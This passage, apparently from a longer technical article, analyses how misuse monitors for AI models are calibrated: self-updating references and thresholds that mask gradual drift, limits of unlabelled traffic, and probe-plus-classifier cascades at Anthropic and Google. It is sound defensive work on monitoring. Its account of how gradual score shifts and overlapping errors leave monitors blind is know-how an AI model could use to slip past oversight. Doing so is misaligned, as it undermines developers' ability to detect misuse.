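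A reference that updates itself without labels can deteriorate because its mistakes lead to more mistakes. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied detectors that look for inputs unlike their training data, using image, text and document models. Some of these detectors keep a collection of apparent outliers and add the most unusual inputs from each new batch. When a batch contains no outliers, they add ordinary inputs instead. Similar ordinary inputs then look more like outliers, so the detector adds more of them.

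Let ρ be the share of the collection that is wrong. Balachandran found that the probability of the next addition being wrong was close to *a* + *b*ρ. The collection settles where this probability equals ρ, which gives

ρ = *a*/(1 − *b*)

With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.5, a tenth of the collection would be wrong. The measured *b* was about 0.947, so even with *a* this small, about 94% would be wrong. In practice, when outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% was wrong, and the detectors' AUROC fell by an average of 0.163.

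A collection of supposedly ordinary inputs, which is closer to a monitor's benign reference, did much less harm, with an average loss of 0.026. Balachandran also shows how to break the loop by judging every candidate against a fixed reserve of known ordinary examples instead of the growing collection. With that rule, the share of wrong examples stayed at or below 11.1% in the main tests.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

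Some monitors avoid a stored reference altogether and adjust the threshold after every score. An alarm raises the threshold a little, and each score without an alarm lowers it by much less. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the standard rule:

*q*<sub>new</sub> = *q*<sub>old</sub> + η(*e* − α)

Here *q* is the threshold, α is the target alarm rate, η is the step size, and *e* is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.1, each score that triggers an alarm raises the threshold by 0.099, and each score that doesn't lowers it by 0.001. These changes balance when one score in 100 triggers an alarm.

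Adding up the changes over any period gives

alarms − α × (number of scores) = (final threshold − initial threshold)/η

This is an accounting identity, true for any sequence of scores. If the threshold stays within a limited range, the long-run alarm rate must approach the target, whatever the monitor measures. An alarm rate of exactly 1% therefore doesn't show that the monitor still detects anything.

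Suppose every score rises permanently by one standard deviation. A fixed threshold set for a 1% alarm rate would give a 9% rate from then on. The self-adjusting threshold would give about ten extra alarms in total, because 1/0.1 = 10, and then its alarm rate would return to 1%. The number of extra alarms doesn't depend on how long the change lasts.

A gradual change is even harder to see. If scores rise by 0.0001 standard deviations per score, the alarm rate settles at 1% + 0.0001/0.1 = 1.1%, even though the scores rise by eight standard deviations over 80,000 scores. In one of Atarmla's simulations, with a 10% target, a gradual rise of this size never pushed the alarm rate above 14%, while a sudden rise half as large briefly pushed it to 26%. The simulation did not use scores from activation monitors, but the identity holds for any scores.

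Knowing how steady the alarm rate should be is a partial remedy. Because the rule keeps correcting itself, the rate varies much less than it would if alarms were independent. Atarmla compared two ways of checking the rate over windows of 800 scores, with thresholds that gave equally few false warnings. When a gradual change added 1.2 percentage points to the alarm rate, the check based on the true variation detected it in all 40 runs, while the check that assumed independent alarms detected it in none.

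Plotting the threshold on a control chart would be even simpler. The chart would clearly show a rise of eight standard deviations, but not whether the benign traffic had changed or misuse had increased.

### Why unlabelled traffic cannot settle the question

Balachandran proves that no method using only unlabelled scores can always tell misuse from a change in benign traffic. The proof compares two sets of 10,000 conversations, using a threshold that used to flag 1% of benign ones. In the first set, 100 conversations are harmful, and their scores are distributed exactly like those of the top 1% of benign conversations, so 199 conversations score above the threshold, 99 of them benign. In the second, there is no misuse, but benign traffic has changed so that 199 benign conversations score above the threshold, with the same distribution of scores as in the first.

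The scores are identical in both situations, so any method that uses only them has to choose the same threshold. To keep the false positive rate at 1% when everything is benign, the threshold has to rise until only 100 of the 199 remain above it. If 100 of the 199 are actually harmful, the monitor now catches only about 50 of them. In general, with a target rate α and a harmful share π, it can catch at most

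α/(α(1 − π) + π)

of the misuse. A developer with labels would have left the threshold alone and caught all of it.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that harmful conversations score no higher than the most suspicious benign ones. The limit also depends on how common misuse is. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate could catch up to 99% of misuse. If 5% of conversations are harmful, the same monitor could catch at most 17%. Using live traffic as a blank is therefore reasonable when misuse is much rarer than the false alarms the developer will accept, and risky otherwise.

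Stored prompts avoid this problem after a model update. Their text and labels stay the same, so any change in their scores must come from the model. If the stored prompts contain no misuse, the developer can use them to correct for the update without mistaking new misuse for a change in the background. They don't help when the traffic changes, because they represent the old traffic.

To re-measure the benign scores, the developer needs some labels from current traffic. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) examines a similar problem in drug discovery, where chemists use a model's scores to choose which molecules to test. To limit the share of chosen molecules that will fail, conformal selection compares each candidate with a reference set of known failures. In the worst cases Choi constructs, even a small mismatch between the reference set and the current failures can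 push that share close to 100%. A small random sample from the current population, with verified labels, provides a sound reference.

Choi shows that adding older reference data to such a sample can help if the old and new failures have the same distribution of scores. If the distributions may differ, a correction can make the combined reference safe. But the corrected method never selects a molecule that the new sample alone would have rejected, so older data add nothing when the developer can't rely on them to match the new data.

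For a monitor, this suggests drawing conversations at random from current traffic, having people label them, and removing the harmful ones. As before, 299 benign conversations are enough to certify a 1% false positive rate. The sample has to be random and include conversations that raised no alarm, because any misuse the monitor missed would be among them. Reviewers also have to be able to recognise the behaviour, and a request to write malware is easier to recognise than a lie.

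## Screening and confirmation: false alarms in production misuse classifiers

When misuse is rare, most of a monitor's alarms will be false even if its false positive rate is very low. Toxicology laboratories face this problem with drug tests, and they check every positive result with a second, more specific test. Anthropic and Google do something similar to catch misuse of their models. A probe screens all the traffic, and a language model examines the suspicious cases.

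### What share of alarms is true

Suppose a million exchanges, each a prompt with the model's reply, include ten harmful ones. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.05% and a detection rate of 90% raises about 500 false alarms and 9 true ones. In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, α is the false positive rate and *d* is the detection rate, the share of alarms that are true is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)α)

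| Harmful exchanges per million | False positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38% | 3,800 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 500 | 900 | 64% |

With ten harmful exchanges per million, perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0009%. Whether 1.8% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer could read 509 exchanges to find nine harmful ones, but a system that refuses automatically would block 500 harmless ones.

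### Why toxicologists test twice

The usual screening test for drugs in urine is an immunoassay, which uses antibodies that bind to the drug. It is cheap and fast, but the antibodies can also bind to similar molecules, so a harmless medicine may cause a positive result. Repeating the immunoassay would probably produce the same error. A mass spectrometer can usually distinguish the medicine from the drug by the mass of their molecules and of the fragments they break into.

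The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023) allow a laboratory to report a specimen as positive for a drug only if an initial test and a confirmatory test are both positive. The confirmatory test must use mass spectrometry or an equivalent method, on a separate portion of the specimen in case someone contaminated or mixed up the first. Federal agencies test about 275,000 urine specimens a year, so even a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly implicate up to 275 people.

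The European Workplace Drug Testing Society's *European Guidelines for Workplace Drug Testing in Urine* (2022) also require the confirmation to use a different technique and chemical principle from the screen. The American guidelines are looser and allow spectrometry for the initial test too. The New York State Department of Health's *Proposed Forensic Toxicology Standards* (2020) called for a different physical or chemical principle. When one laboratory commented that some laboratories use chromatography with mass spectrometry for both tests, the state replied that its standard didn't prohibit this, because the laboratory director could decide whether the confirmation method was acceptable. Using the same method twice still protects against a mix-up, but an interferent that affects the method can cause the same error both times.

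### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads that model's activations during every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average:

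0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Averaging the two scores is less strict than requiring two positive results. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0, the probe's score is 6 and the classifier's is −4. The average is 1, so the system raises an alarm even though the classifier's score is below the threshold. A drug-testing laboratory would report a negative result if the screening test was positive but the confirmatory test was negative.

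The probe's main benefit is that it uses little compute. In an earlier version, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, that version takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. This difference accounts for the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

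The probe produces a new score with every token, so a single stray token could trigger the second stage. To prevent this, the researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens. A lone token that scores 10 among zeros then gives an average of only 0.6, while 16 tokens that each score 3 give an average of 3. Much shorter and much longer windows both worked less well. In use, the system keeps a running average instead:

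new average = *a* × current score + (1 − *a*) × old average

The running average requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores. When *a* is 0.1, a single score of 10 raises the average by 1, and this effect shrinks by a tenth with each further token. The developer has to use the same running average to score the benign text that sets the threshold.

Training also has to handle labels that apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with the same innocent sentences as a harmless one, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat those sentences as suspicious. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight each position by the exponential of its averaged score, so a position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. This barely penalizes the probe for giving an innocent opening a low score, but heavily penalizes a confident alarm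 in a harmless exchange.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic set the thresholds for its earlier systems on public WildChat conversations. For two of them, the target was a refusal rate of 0.1%. For the cascade of two language models, it was a 0.1% flag rate for the second stage on its own. These are the refusal rates on Anthropic's own traffic:

| System | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.073% |
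| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% |

The systems in the first two rows had the same target on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much real traffic as the other. WildChat was therefore not an accurate blank for this traffic, though it was a conservative one, since all the rates were below 0.1%.

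The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, which scored live traffic without affecting users. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported for the previous generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. However, the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is a net increase of only about 19 refusals over the same model without classifiers, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Those classifiers also covered only chemical weapons. A version whose rules covered the other weapons too had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

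Sharma and colleagues also chose looser thresholds, allowing up to 0.5 percentage points more false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations and a false positive rate of up to 5% on single prompts. By the time Anthropic added the probe, its other systems were already well below 0.38%, and two of them refused less than the new one. So the system needed much less compute with the probe, but nothing in the table suggests that the probe reduced false alarms.

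### Why a flag rate is not a false positive rate

Certifying a false positive rate of at most 0.05% with 95% confidence takes 5,990 independent benign exchanges without an alarm. With 5,000 conversations and no alarms, the lowest limit that could be certified is 0.06%. A monitor with an actual rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the required limit, would pass the 5,990-exchange test only 55% of the time.

A month of live traffic easily provides enough exchanges, but nobody knows which of them are benign. The flag rate counts true alarms as well as false ones:

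flag rate = (1 − π)α + π*d*

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, assumes that harmful inputs are a negligible share of traffic, which is reasonable for calculating computing costs. But even rare harmful inputs can account for a substantial share of flags. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches 90% of those, then 90 of the 500 flags per million exchanges are correct, and the false positive rate is 0.041%, not 0.05%.

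When misuse is rare, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, so the flag rate is still a useful approximate upper bound. An increase in refusals, such as the 0.38% figure, is harder to interpret because it leaves out every request the model would have refused anyway, whether harmful or harmless.

The developer can have people label the flagged exchanges to separate true alarms from false ones. At 500 flagged exchanges per million, this is far less work than labelling a random sample large enough to contain many alarms.

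### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues instruct a Gemini model to classify a prompt only when the score from their cyber-misuse probe is inconclusive, meaning it falls between two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes as benign, and one that scores above the upper threshold raises an alarm immediately.

Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini on every case also had a lower weighted error rate than Gemini. These improvements are tentative because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers found the best share by comparing results on the test data.

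This design does not correct the probe's highest-scoring false alarms. Checking them would probably add little expense. If 0.5% of prompts score above the upper threshold, sending those to Gemini too would raise its share of traffic from 8% to 8.5%.

### Whether the two stages make different mistakes

A second stage reduces false alarms only if it clears benign cases that the first stage flags. Suppose the first stage flags 5.5% of benign exchanges, the second would flag 0.1% on its own, and an alarm requires both. If their errors are independent, the combined false positive rate is 5.5% × 0.1% = 0.0055%. If the first stage flags every benign exchange that the second would flag, the combined rate is 0.1%, and the first stage saves money without preventing any false alarms.

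Requiring two positives also loses some detections. If each stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and their misses are independent, only about 90% test positive at both.

Errors can overlap even when neither stage influences the other, because both may respond to the same context. In this invented example, the two stages make independent errors within each kind of traffic:

| Benign traffic | Share of traffic | First stage flags | Second stage would flag | Both flag |
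|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 1% | 60% | 8% | 4.8% |
| Everything else | 99% | 5% | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| All | 100% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 0.049% |

The combined false-alarm rate is almost nine times what it would be if false alarms in screening and confirmation were independent across all traffic. About 98% of the false alarms come from people who ask about biology and chemistry, and one in 21 of their exchanges raises an alarm.

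Anthropic's production figures suggest that the errors of its two classifier stages overlap. The single classifier refused 0.038% of traffic, and the cascade of two language models refused 0.036%, although its first stage passed only about 10% of traffic to the second. If the errors were independent, the first stage should have cut refusals to about a tenth, or 0.004%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic also changed the underlying models between the two systems, and some of the refusals may have been correct.

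A probe might overlap less with a language model, since it reads activations instead of text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information. The probe's ranking of the exchanges correlated less with the Haiku classifier's ranking than a smaller language model's did. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores also caught more harmful exchanges than either did alone, and more than a combination of the two language models, which takes more compute. Each system had a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, so the gain didn't come from extra false alarms on that data. The researchers chose the weights on the test set, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

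This is good evidence that the two stages miss different harmful exchanges. It is much weaker evidence about false alarms, because the correlation comes from attempted misuse, while WildChat is mostly ordinary conversation. To find out whether the stages also raise different false alarms, a developer would have to compare their scores on benign biology and chemistry questions. The probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, and Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers, which had no probe, increased false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions. Scientific context therefore seems to affect both methods.

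In Google's study, the probe flagged about 10 of 149 benign security questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 21. These separate rates don't determine how many questions both flagged. If the errors were independent, both would have flagged only one or two of the same questions. If the errors overlapped completely, Gemini would have flagged all ten of the probe's false alarms and cleared none.

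Cunningham, Peng and colleagues have indirect evidence that the classifiers in a cascade can make different errors on benign text. Some of their cascades performed slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, even though the first stage could only remove cases from consideration. They think this happened because the first stage removed many more of the strong classifier's false positives than of its correct detections. Their benign test data included many prompts that merely sound harmful, which makes it a more relevant test than ordinary chat, but they didn't directly measure how much the classifiers' errors overlap.

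Shared training data could also produce shared errors. Anthropic's researchers trained the probe in these comparisons on much the same exchanges as the Haiku classifier, to reproduce the scores of another language-model classifier. If that data wrongly labels some kind of legitimate research as harmful, both stages can learn the mistake. A laboratory would have the same problem if it calibrated both of its drug tests with one mislabelled standard.

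Sometimes both tests are right about the substance, but the person has done nothing wrong. A urine specimen may contain codeine because a doctor prescribed it. The American guidelines therefore require a physician to review positive results, and the physician can report a negative if the person has a valid prescription. Similarly, when a vaccine researcher asks about a dangerous virus, both stages may correctly recognise the subject, and a third classifier reading the same text would probably agree. To clear the researcher, the developer needs information from outside the exchange, such as proof of where the researcher works.
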